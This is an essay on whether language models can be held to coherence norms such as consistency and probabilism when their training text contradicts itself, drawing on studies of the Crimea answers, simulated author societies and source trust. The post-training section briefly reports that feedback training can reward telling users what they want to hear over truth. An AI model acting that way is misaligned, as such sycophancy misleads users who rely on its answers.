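# Whether language models should be held to coherence norms when their training data are inconsistent

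## What coherence norms require and how language models are trained

Coherence norms are requirements on how a thinker's beliefs fit together. The best known forbids believing both a claim and its denial. Others concern degrees of confidence. For example, someone who is 90% sure that it will rain should not also be 60% sure that it will stay dry. Philosophers developed these norms for human beings, and philosophers and computer scientists now disagree about whether they apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from enormous amounts of text whose authors contradict one another, so it is not obvious that anyone can fault them for giving inconsistent answers.

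A language model can answer the same question differently depending on the language it is asked in. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, asked several models multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories in the languages of the countries that claim them. When they asked in Russian whether Crimea is a territory of Russia or of Ukraine, GPT-4, then among the most powerful models available, answered Russia and noted the international recognition of Ukraine's claim. When they asked in Ukrainian, it answered Ukraine and noted that the annexation was illegal. Small changes to the instructions also changed the answers. When told to begin "As a UN peacekeeper", GPT-4 answered Ukraine in both languages. When told to reason from religion and language first, it answered Ukraine when asked in Russian and Russia when asked in Ukrainian.

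Li, Haider and Callison-Burch infer that text in different languages carries different views of which country owns which territory, though they did not inspect GPT-4's training text. Later work makes this explanation plausible. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, an open collection of web pages for training language models. They found that Russian and Ukrainian outlets take opposing stances on Crimea, with Russian outlets stressing who controls the peninsula and Ukrainian outlets stressing whose borders other states recognise. FineWeb appeared after GPT-4, but it draws on web crawls going back to 2013.

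Newer models seem to contradict themselves less sharply. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate twenty statements about the war in 112 languages. He subtracted agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from agreement with the pro-Russian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The pooled answers favoured Ukraine in every language, but by 70.49 points in Ukrainian and only 44.97 in Russian. Chupilkin does not trace this gap to training data either.

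GPT-4's two answers may be consistent. If "territory of" means control in one conversation and legal title in the other, both answers can be true, and the notes GPT-4 attached suggest that it may be using the phrase in something like this way. The instructions, however, required it to pick one country. For a clean example, suppose that the phrase means the same thing both times, and let p be the claim that Crimea is a territory of Russia. GPT-4 then affirms p in one conversation and, by naming the rival claimant, affirms not-p in the other.

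### The norms

The simplest coherence norm is consistency, which says that a thinker should not hold beliefs that cannot all be true. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a violation: believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not. Three beliefs can also be inconsistent even when any two of them could be true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs.

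Closure requires more than consistency: a thinker must also believe what follows from her beliefs. A man who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly must also believe that he himself can fly. If he has merely never drawn that conclusion, he violates closure but not consistency, since his beliefs don't contradict each other. Without some limit the norm is absurd, because every belief has infinitely many trivial consequences, and some consequences take a long proof to find. The more defensible version covers only obvious implications. A model would violate this version if it affirmed that Crimea is a territory of Russia and that Yalta is in Crimea, but would not affirm that Yalta is in a territory of Russia.

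Beliefs also come in strengths. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 to 1, and probabilism is the view that a thinker's credences ought to satisfy the axioms of probability. Writing cr(p) for the credence in p, the axioms are:

- cr(p) is never below 0;
- cr(t) = 1 for any logical truth t;
- cr(p or q) = cr(p) + cr(q) whenever p and q cannot both be true.

Because "p or not-p" is a logical truth and its two halves exclude each other, cr(p) + cr(not-p) = 1. Someone with credence 0.6 in p and 0.41 in not-p violates this norm by one hundredth, though she may hold no contradictory beliefs. The axioms also yield a counterpart to closure. If p implies q, then cr(q) cannot be lower than cr(p), because cr(q) is cr(p) plus the credence that q is true without p, which is at least 0. Chupilkin's newer models, which lean the same way everywhere but by different amounts,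 seem closer to violating probabilism than consistency. The comparison is loose, since agreement with a statement on a numerical scale is not yet a credence.

Consistency, closure and the axioms of probability concern a thinker's state at a single time, but there are also norms for how that state should change. The standard one for credences, conditionalization, requires a thinker who learns e, and nothing else, to change her credence in p to cr(p and e) / cr(e), using her old credences. If she had credence 0.5 in dark clouds and 0.4 in dark clouds followed by rain, then on seeing the clouds she should have credence 0.8 in rain. Hofweber and colleagues defend only the norms for a single time. They doubt that norms for change over time apply to present models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model.

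The distinction matters for the Crimea case. A person who affirms p on Monday and not-p on Thursday may have changed her mind, and then the only question is whether she had good grounds. This defense does not work for GPT-4, because its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts, do not change between conversations, and what a user typed in Russian plays no part in the conversation in Ukrainian. If the two answers express beliefs of the system itself, it holds both beliefs at once, but if each conversation has its own beliefs, perhaps no single thinker holds both.

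Coherence also differs from responding correctly to evidence. A convinced astrologer may have beliefs that fit together, and the usual complaint against her is that the evidence does not support them. Similarly, a model that answered "Russia" in every language would be consistent, whatever the merits of the answer. Conversely, one can recognize the conflict between GPT-4's answers without knowing anything about the evidence. A supporter of Kyiv, a supporter of Moscow and a reader who has never heard of the place can all agree that p and not-p are inconsistent. Philosophers dispute whether coherence has any authority of its own or only derives it from reasons such as evidence.

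### Rational, irrational and arational

Computer scientists often call a system rational when it does its job well. Hofweber and colleagues instead ask about a system's internal states, specifically whether it has beliefs and whether those beliefs relate to one another as they should. In this sense, "rational" has two opposites, "irrational" and "arational". A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because norms of rationality apply to her and she fails to meet them. A toaster cannot fail to meet these norms because they do not apply to it, so it is arational. Davidson (2004), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, makes the same distinction when he calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason".

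A library that keeps both Russian and Ukrainian newspapers holds many contradictory claims, but nobody thinks the library is irrational. A historian who read all the newspapers and believed both sides of a contradiction would be irrational. Much of the controversy is about whether a language model is more like the library or the historian.

The consistency of a model's answers does not by itself show whether the model is rational or irrational, since an arational system could produce either consistent or contradictory answers. A pocket calculator, for example, is arational but does not contradict itself.

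### How developers train a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". To produce text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation.

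Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over a corpus, a body of text that may contain trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error in predicting each next token. This procedure never checks whether a sentence is true. If a Russian page places Crimea in Russia and a Ukrainian page places it in Ukraine, the model is trained to predict both, and it does better by predicting each claim in its own context than by applying a single view to both. Reference works also contain contradictions. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates, from a random sample of 700 facts, that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points.

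A model that has gone through only this stage, called a pretrained model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model further on examples of prompts with good responses and then adjust it towards the responses that human raters prefer, for instance because they are helpful or honest. Post-training can reward an answer for being true, whereas pretraining rewards only a match with the corpus. Because of this difference, Hofweber and colleagues hold that pretrained models are generally arational, while a model that has had post-training for truthfulness can come under coherence norms. GPT-4 had been through post-training when it gave its two answers about Crimea, so post-training does not remove every contradiction that pretraining may leave.

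Facts about how a language model was trained matter a good deal, but it takes further argument to show from them whether the model has beliefs. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts tokens. That argument ignores post-training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does.

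### What "held to the norm" can mean

The claim that language models should be held to coherence norms may be about the models, the people who interpret them, or the people who build them. One can accept some of these versions and reject the others.

If the claim that language models should be held to coherence norms is about the models themselves, it means that a model's own states are open to criticism when they do not cohere, as a person's are. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether this is so. For GPT-4 to be open to this criticism, it must have beliefs, the norms must apply to those beliefs, and the two answers about Crimea must express beliefs of the same thinker.

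As a claim about interpretation, it means that nobody can ascribe beliefs to a system without assuming that the system is largely coherent. This comes from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its behaviour well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the idea into a test without endorsing it as a theory of what belief is. They gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains, such as whether to screen a given patient for kidney disease. They inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of its responses to a case and used that number to predict the other responses. The predictions ranked the responses correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time for highly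 capable models, and much less often for weaker ones.

An interpreter who tried the same with GPT-4 and Crimea would do badly, since no single degree of belief in p fits both the answer "Russia" and the answer "Ukraine". Without faulting GPT-4, he may decide that it has no belief about Crimea, or that he picked the wrong believer. Smolin and Wilder mention other candidates, namely a single running conversation or a persona, meaning a character or kind of author whose text the model produces in a given context. Each conversation about Crimea contains one definite answer. On this reading, incoherence is some evidence against ascribing a belief, but it isn't conclusive, because people are also incoherent and still have beliefs.

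As a claim about developers, it means that they ought to build systems whose outputs cohere. The reasons concern the people who rely on those outputs. Li and colleagues object to GPT-4's behaviour on these grounds. They write that adapting an answer to a user's culture may be desirable, but that two people who ask the same question about a border should not receive different facts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, observe that people who ask a model for forecasts may implicitly trust that the numbers come from a coherent picture of the world, and they discuss training methods that might make this true. *Latent Coherence* (2026) adds a safety reason, since some proposals for safe AI systems depend on combining a model's probability judgments, and it treats measuring the coherence of those judgments as a necessary step. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes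 a proposal to make consistency across related questions a training objective in its own right.

None of these reasons requires that a model believe anything. A critic can hold that OpenAI ought to have prevented the two answers about Crimea while regarding GPT-4 as arational. A developer's success in making the answers agree also doesn't establish whether the model has beliefs. The peacekeeper instruction made the two answers agree, but when instructed to answer as a citizen of the country concerned, the same model again answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian. A developer might want both answers, for example in a tool that drafts practice speeches for both sides of a debate.

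If a model contradicts itself because its training text was inconsistent, that may be a reason not to criticise the model, which was only supposed to match the text. It is a much weaker excuse for the developers, who chose the text and knew that people would rely on the answers.

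## What a model learns from text that contradicts itself

Matching inconsistent training text more closely does not always make a model contradict itself more. A model trained on authors who disagree with one another can still have perfectly coherent credences, though its beliefs can be inconsistent even when each author is consistent.

Suppose that Dora, Emil and Fay write about three cities. Dora thinks that their order from north to south is A, B, C. Emil thinks it is B, C, A, and Fay thinks it is C, A, B. None of them contradicts herself or himself. They vote as follows:

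| | A is north of B | B is north of C | C is north of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora (A, B, C) | yes | yes | no |
| Emil (B, C, A) | no | yes | yes |
| Fay (C, A, B) | yes | no | yes |
| Share of yes votes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose three voters consider the sentences "A is north of B", "B is north of C" and "A is not north of C", and each sentence gets two votes. The three can't all be true, because the first two imply that A is north of C. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. Majority voting on each sentence separately can produce an inconsistent set even when every voter is consistent.

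Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, proposed that language models run into the discursive dilemma during pretraining. They found that one model, XLM-RoBERTa, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. They reasoned that if a model's confidence in a sentence follows how often authors affirm it, that confidence is in effect the result of a separate vote on each sentence, and circles like this one are to be expected.

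The proposal can't explain every contradiction. If each author is consistent, majority voting can produce a contradiction only among three or more sentences that conflict jointly, with no conflict in any smaller group of them. A claim and its denial can't both win more than half the votes, so a single vote across the whole corpus could not have produced GPT-4's two answers about Crimea. Those answers make more sense if the voters change with the context, so that mostly Russian authors determine the answer in Russian and mostly Ukrainian authors determine the answer in Ukrainian.

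### Vote shares read as credences

A model could use the vote shares as its credences instead of believing whatever wins the vote. It would then have a credence of 2/3 in each of the three sentences about the cities. At most two of these sentences can be true, so coherent credences in them can sum to at most 2. The vote shares sum to exactly 2, so they are just within the limit and are coherent.

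This is no accident, because an average of consistent opinions is always a probability function. Suppose there are n authors, each with a consistent opinion on every sentence, and let vᵢ(p) be 1 if author i accepts p and 0 if she rejects it. The vote share is

cr(p) = (v₁(p) + v₂(p) + … + vₙ(p)) / n

If every author is consistent, the share of authors who accept a sentence satisfies the three axioms of probability. The share is never below 0. It is 1 for a logical truth, because every consistent author accepts it. And if p and q cannot both be true, an author who accepts "p or q" accepts exactly one of them, so the shares for p and q add up to the share for "p or q". The same reasoning works if the authors have coherent credences instead of accepting or rejecting each sentence outright, or if some authors count for more than others, as long as each author has the same weight on every sentence.

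The average is also the chance that an author picked at random accepts the sentence. A pretrained model starting a new page with no clue to who wrote it has roughly the same uncertainty, and it predicts best by giving each claim a probability that matches how often authors make it. As the page goes on, the model should narrow down the possible authors. If the page begins with "A is north of B", the author isn't Emil. If "B is north of C" follows, the author isn't Fay either, and the model should now give no probability to "C is north of A". Assuming that each page has a single author, a perfect predictor would therefore never write all three sentences on one page.

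The model could still make all three claims on separate pages. Suppose someone asks it the three questions in three new conversations. If it always gives the likelier answer, it will say yes three times and contradict itself. If it instead picks each answer at random in proportion to its credences, with a 2/3 chance of yes, it will say yes to all three with probability 8/27 and no to all three with probability 1/27. Three noes are also inconsistent, because they describe the same circle in reverse. The model that answers at random therefore gives an inconsistent set of answers a third of the time, even though its credences are coherent. Inconsistent answers in separate conversations are thus weak evidence of incoherent credences.

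So disagreement between authors is not enough to make a model's credences incoherent. Something else has to go wrong, and this can happen in several ways.

A model can form inconsistent beliefs if it fully believes every claim that more than half of the writers in its training data accept, as in a majority vote. Its credences stay coherent if they match the share of writers who accept each claim, but its beliefs may not. Raising the threshold above one half helps only to a limited extent. Suppose a hundred writers each rank a hundred cities from north to south by following the same circular list, but each starts at a different city. Then 99% of them accept that any given city is north of the next one on the list. These hundred claims cannot all be true, because together they imply that each city is north of itself.

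A single author may also be inconsistent. If a fourth author affirms all three sentences about the cities, each share rises to 3/4 and their sum rises to 2.25, which is too high for coherent credences.

The averaging result also fails when different authors address different sentences. Suppose Dora, Emil and Fay write only about neighbours in their own orderings. Dora compares A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Emil never compares A with B, and Fay never compares B with C. Each leaves out the one sentence they would have denied, so everyone who addresses a given sentence agrees with it. A model that matched the text would be certain of all three sentences, and its credences would sum to 3, even though every author was honest and consistent.

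Real corpora surely meet the last two conditions, since nobody writes about everything and some people contradict themselves. The averaging result therefore doesn't show that pretraining on web text produces coherent credences, but it does undercut the simplest version of the claim that contradictory text must lead to incoherence.

### Models trained on simulated authors

All of this is hard to test on a web corpus, because nobody knows what all its authors believe. Betz and Richardson instead simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each of whom ranked some of 200 objects. The authors wrote in an artificial language whose sentences only compare two objects, and can be read as saying that one tennis player is taller or shorter than another. Every author was consistent and wrote only what she believed. In half of the societies authors could express all of their beliefs, while in the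 other half they could only compare objects fairly close together in their own ranking, as Dora wrote only about neighbouring cities.

For each society, Betz and Richardson trained a new model from scratch on about 100,000 texts. To measure the model's degree of belief that one player is taller than another, they hid the word for "taller" in the sentence and took the probability the model assigned to that word. They compared this probability with the society's vote share, counting an author who was silent on the comparison as half a vote.

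Where most authors had expressed an opinion, the models followed the votes fairly well, with a typical gap of 10 to 15 percentage points. Where no author had expressed one, the vote share was 50% by definition, but the models were typically 34 to 44 points away from it, so they did not stay neutral on matters that the corpus left open.

To count inconsistencies, Betz and Richardson took sets of three sentences that cannot all be true, like those about the cities. Some models violated the resulting constraint in as many as one set in five. Models with more violations tended to come from societies whose vote shares also had more violations, with a correlation of 0.54. The researchers concluded, "for lack of an alternative explanation", that the models were inconsistent because they had aggregated judgments sentence by sentence.

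However, a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation between models unexplained, and the study contains another possible explanation. Most of the models were overconfident, with degrees of belief more extreme than the vote shares. Overconfidence can make a model incoherent even when the votes are coherent. A model that exaggerates each 2/3 in the example to 0.8 has credences that sum to 2.4.

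The constraint is also stricter than probability theory. It comes from fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, and it requires the two lowest of the three degrees of belief to sum to at most 1. The vote shares of Dora, Emil and Fay are coherent but break this rule, since 2/3 + 2/3 is more than 1. The degrees in Betz and Richardson's example of a violation, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, sum to exactly 2 and are also coherent. In the societies whose authors could express everything they believed, the vote shares were always coherent, so every violation in those shares broke only the stricter rule. Betz and Richardson's figure of one in five therefore does not estimate how often the models broke the laws of probability.

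In the second half of the experiment, Betz and Richardson tried to repair the models. They prompted each model with sentences in which it had high confidence, let it continue the text, and trained it on the result. The simulated authors had written in small arguments, with premises followed by conclusions, and the models had learned to do the same. They therefore tended to write out what followed from the sentences in the prompt, including some conclusions they had given a low probability. Training on these conclusions raised their probability. For the most diverse societies with 15 authors and limited expression, violations fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original corpus brought no comparable improvement, so the gain came from the models' own texts.

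The gain was only in consistency. The simulated world contained no facts about who was really taller, so the experiment cannot show whether a model that removes its contradictions becomes more accurate.

In a follow-up, Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, measured coherence more directly. They trained 60 new models in a similar way and checked them against several laws of probability. One is that credences in a claim and its denial sum to 1. The models satisfied it from the start, but this was an easy test, because the words for "taller" and "shorter" competed for the same gap in the sentence. They did worse on a law that connects different sentences:

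cr(p given q) × cr(q) = cr(q given p) × cr(p)

The credence in p and q together can be computed in two ways, which should give the same result. After pretraining, the two results often differed. The order of the sentences in a prompt also made a difference when it should not have. Training on self-generated text reduced both faults.

The follow-up again included a test that goes beyond probability theory, as Betz and Richardson acknowledge. If two sentences jointly imply a third, the test requires the credence in the third to be at least the product of the credences in the first two. The vote on the cities fails this test. "A is north of B" and "B is north of C" each have a share of 2/3, so "A is north of C" would need at least 4/9, but only Dora accepts it, which gives it 1/3. That share is high enough to satisfy probability theory.

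The researchers then added to the training text a sentence that contradicted something all the simulated authors had agreed on. When the models kept training on their own texts, they came to accept the sentence and adjusted related credences, partly as conditionalization requires. But they also changed their conditional credences, which should stay fixed under conditionalization. Betz and Richardson call the models "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". Models that trained on the new sentence alone also accepted it, but their other credences became much less coherent.

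Both studies used small models and a language with only two predicates, and both papers describe how much of the inconsistency of larger models comes from the same source as an open question. The experiments show that pretraining on text by consistent authors can produce an incoherent model, and that further training can remove much of the incoherence without correcting the corpus.

### Correct and incorrect answers in equal numbers

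Often one side of a contradiction in a corpus is wrong. If correct and incorrect statements were equally common, would a model trained only to predict text favour the correct ones?

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The mistakes were random in some corpora and systematic in others, where the incorrect solutions applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type. He measured how much probability each model gave to the correct solution.

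The obvious way to do this is to compare the correct solution with the mistake that the corpus contained. Krestnikov argues that this comparison exaggerates the preference for correct answers. Suppose that a problem allows twelve different mistakes, and that a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but not which mistake goes with which problem. It gives 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each mistake. The correct solution beats any single mistake easily, although the model has done nothing except match the frequencies. To avoid this, Krestnikov adds up the probabilities of all the mistakes that his program could have generated:

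share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(all possible mistakes))

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many mistakes are possible. The results for his four main sizes of model were as follows:

| Parameters | Share of correct solution, random errors | How often it beats the actual mistake, random errors | Share of correct solution, coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
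| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, 9 points more than frequency matching would. Counting how often the correct solution was more probable than the actual mistake would have made this advantage look four times as large. The smaller models' low shares don't show that they favored mistakes, because small models assign some probability to strings that never occurred, and all of it counts against the correct solution. In a second corpus, where each problem had either a correct or an incorrect solution but not both, the preference for correct solutions appeared at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

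The correct solution had no advantage at any size when the false solutions followed a coherent rule. Its shares were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

A version of the experiment with Wikipedia text had a similar result. Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on in copies of Wikipedia paragraphs, and trained models on an even mix of true and altered text. The true paragraph was more predictable to the models in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. For prediction, a falsehood that a corpus repeats consistently is as good as the truth. Frequency also mattered. When 60% of the mathematical solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution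 in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%.

These results suggest that a model's accuracy depends on whether it can predict the mistake. To test this, Krestnikov kept the same list of possible mistakes for each problem and changed the method of choosing among them. When the mistakes were chosen at random, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution 54.5% to 56.8% of the time. When one visible digit of the problem determined the mistake, so that a model could learn which mistake to expect, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. When the mistake depended on two or three digits, a rule that was harder to learn, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%.

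The models in the one-digit condition did not give the false answer more probability than the correct one. In the models with 474 million parameters, for example, the correct solution still got 65.1% of the probability when compared with the chosen mistake alone. Its share fell below 50% only when the other mistakes were included, and it is unclear whether the models had moved towards the false system or had just become less certain of the correct solution.

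One false rule was an exception to the finding about coherent rules. It added the same constant to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the solution correct. The correct solution got 55.6% against this rule at 86 million parameters, and more in smaller models. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it is unclear which features let a false rule compete with the correct one.

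The study is a preprint by a single author, Krestnikov, who withdraws several claims from its first version. He had argued that models prefer whichever set of answers has the shorter description, so a more complicated set of false rules would do worse against the correct one. His evidence was that the correct solution won 79% of comparisons when he used two false rules, up from 47% with one. With the new measure, its share hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. He also no longer claims that the effect appears at every size or that models favour coherent errors over the truth. The remaining findings have passed a harder test than the old ones did, but other researchers should still repeat them, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

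If the findings hold more widely, pretraining should filter out careless mistakes better than organised disagreement. The dispute over Crimea is organised, since each side's claims fit together and the language a page is written in is a good clue to which side's claims will follow. But Krestnikov's corpora contained nothing else that bore on which answer was right, whereas a web corpus also contains maps, treaties and court rulings.

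### Learning which sources to trust

A simple vote gives every author the same weight. A historian would trust some more than others, and some evidence suggests that models learn to do something similar.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on questions about famous people, with each name replaced by a meaningless alias. Separate statements linked aliases to names, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which represented its source. Statements from one source always agreed with the answers to the training questions, and statements from the other never did.

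The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, this time without any questions that could reveal which statements were right. Afterwards, the model answered questions about a new alias better if the statement about it had come from the reliable source. It had learned to predict the text of both sources about equally well, but the reliable source's statements had more effect on its answers to other questions. A model trained on prediction therefore need not treat all its text alike.

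The learned trust could outweigh the truth of a particular statement. When the reliable source was right only 95% of the time and the unreliable source was wrong only 95% of the time, a false statement from the reliable source influenced the model more than a true statement from the unreliable one. A person who relies on a reputable newspaper can be misled in the same way.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that the weight changes that help a model predict a statement were more similar to those that help it answer the matching questions when the statement came from the reliable source. Learning such a statement therefore tends to improve the answers as well. They don't know what causes this similarity. They also trained a simple classifier to detect from the model's internal activity which source had introduced an alias, but it failed in the standard version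 of the experiment. The source's reliability seems to affect what the model learns from the text during training, and the model probably does not look up the source when it answers.

The effect was small and appeared only when the person's name came last in the statement. In one test, statements from a source new to the model did better than those from the reliable source, a result the researchers could not explain. They used artificial data throughout and list a test on realistic training text as future work.

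Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, used text closer to real training data. They invented 1,000 people, each with two conflicting biographies in different styles. After training on both, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style version in 63.9% of comparisons. It also favored newspaper style over social media style, and correct spelling over poor spelling, by slightly smaller margins. The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching their style.

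The researchers think models learn to favour the kind of text that agrees with most other text. To test this, they attributed the biographies to made-up newspapers and added more biographies that supported one group of newspapers more often than the other. The model came to favour the group with more support, even for people the extra biographies didn't cover. This happened even when the model could tell the groups apart only by whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. The researchers could also undo the preference for newspapers over novels that the model had learned in pretraining. The preference disappeared when they gave both equal support and reversed when they gave novels nine times as much.

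Trusting sources in this way is better than counting votes, because a source that has been reliable on some matters is given more weight on others. But a source is judged reliable when it agrees with the majority, so if most of a corpus is wrong about a subject, the sources that repeat the error will look reliable. In the biographies used by Li, Cao and colleagues, there was no truth to find and a model could do no better than follow the majority, but on real subjects following the majority can lead a model to a false answer.

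Newer work suggests that credibility may matter less than these two studies imply. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that presented false claims as fact, and rewrote the documents to make their sources look more or less credible. This made little difference to how strongly the models took up the claims. It mattered more that the documents agreed with the invented story and stated the claim directly. Part of the difference in results may come from the set-up, because Li, Cao and colleagues set sources against each other within the training text, whereas the synthetic documents all supported the same story.

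Models also weigh sources in a prompt, where no training takes place. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from invented sources and found that they preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media. But repeating what the less credible source had said was enough to reverse this preference. A historian who found the same rumour twice would check whether the second report was independent of the first, because a mere copy would give her no more reason to believe it.

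## Whether language models have beliefs that the norms could govern

Training leaves a language model with a great deal of information, some of it contradictory. Coherence norms apply to this information only if some of it amounts to belief. Knowing something means believing it, so a model that knows that Paris is the capital of France has at least one belief. Many models reliably give this answer, but Hofweber and colleagues think it is too quick to infer knowledge from that, because people can learn from things that know nothing. For example, people learn what words mean from dictionaries and which animals have passed from tracks in the snow.

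Hofweber and colleagues grant that the states inside a language model represent the world, although doubts about this are more familiar than their own. They question what kind of representations these are, since people also represent things they imagine but don't believe.

### The argument from truth

What sets belief apart, on this account, is its standard of correctness, meaning what a state must achieve in order not to be defective. If a man imagines that he is the head chef of a French restaurant when he isn't, there is nothing wrong with his imagining. If he believes it, his belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen. The argument about language models then runs as follows:

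1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
2. The standard of correctness for a state inside a model depends on what the model is supposed to do.
3. A pretrained model is only supposed to predict the text of its corpus.
4. Its internal states are therefore correct if they help it predict that text and defective if they do not, whether or not they are true.
5. So none of them is a belief.

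A pretrained model may predict text best by building a world model, a representation of the world and of the people who write about it. Hofweber and colleagues accept this, and also that an accurate world model will usually predict better than an inaccurate one, but they deny that this makes it a set of beliefs. An inaccurate world model might sometimes be simpler and predict better, and then nothing would be wrong with it. Krestnikov's models, for example, did not favor the correct solutions when half of the solutions in the corpus followed a coherent false rule, and as predictors they had made no mistake.

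Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways that truth can still become part of the standard. The most important in practice is post-training. If raters reward truthful answers, training favours the internal states that help to produce them, and truthfulness becomes part of what those states are for. The second is perception. A model that receives images from a camera could have states that respond to what is in front of it, as human beliefs respond to what people see and hear. Training on pictures is not enough, since a model trained on images from comic books would not perceive anything just because of that training. Finally, developers could pretrain a model on text that they chose because it is true.

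On this account, it is not enough for the training text to happen to be true. Suppose two companies pretrain identical models on the same true sentences, but one chose the text because it was true and the other because it was cheap. The first company's model may then have beliefs, but the second's does not, because truth was no part of its purpose. Functions often work this way. A stone that happens to be shaped like a hammer is not a defective hammer if it breaks at the first blow. But Hofweber and colleagues care about rationality partly because it helps to explain and predict behaviour, and these two models behave identically, so the difference between them cannot explain anything they do.

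The case also raises a problem about ordinary pretrained models. Many developers pretrain on web text to build a truthful assistant later, so one could argue that truth was part of their purpose from the start. This matters if developers' purposes can make truth part of the standard. Hofweber and colleagues admit that it is unclear what gives a state truth as its standard, but their argument requires an answer.

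### What post-training rewards

Raters can't reward truth directly, only what they believe to be true, so if they share a mistake, training favours repeating it. Hofweber and colleagues raise this objection themselves and compare it to an old problem about human perception, which arguably shows people only how the world appears. The comparison seems fair. A child also learns from adults who approve of what they take to be true, and we don't think the adults' agreement makes the child's beliefs correct.

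A harder problem is that raters also reward things other than truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues list helpfulness, concision and elegance alongside it, and developers also train models to avoid harmful answers, which can mean not answering. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as making models more conversational and better at telling users what they want to hear. An internal state that helps a model guess a user's view of Crimea may earn a high reward because the answer is welcome, whether or not it is true, so truth is not the standard for that state. Hofweber and colleagues are too generous in treating models trained on human feedback as trained for truthfulness. Whether a model was trained for truthfulness depends on what the developers asked the raters to reward and what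 the raters actually rewarded.

Rewarding a model for accuracy in some conversations and agreeableness in others does not rule out its having beliefs. Such a model might perform better if it tracked the truth and its users' opinions separately, and the states that track the truth could then be beliefs. But the reward does not guarantee this separation, so one would have to examine the model's internal states to find out whether it exists.

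### Whether prediction can select for truth

Pretraining may also do more to make models track the truth than the argument from truth implies. Herrmann and Levinstein compare pretraining to natural selection, which favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants but still produced humans who track the truth, at least in some domains and some of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that a model predicting the words of a physics textbook would benefit from some grasp of physics.

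Hofweber and colleagues can accept all of this. They deny only that truth is the standard for the model's representations, and truth can be a useful means without being the standard. But the comparison with evolution raises a problem for them here too. If a state takes its standard from the goal of the process that produced it, then human beliefs are correct when they help people reproduce, even if they are false. Anyone who holds that truth is the standard of belief has to reject this. They must therefore accept that a state can have truth as its standard even though the process that produced it selected for something else, and it is unclear why this should be possible in evolution but not in pretraining.

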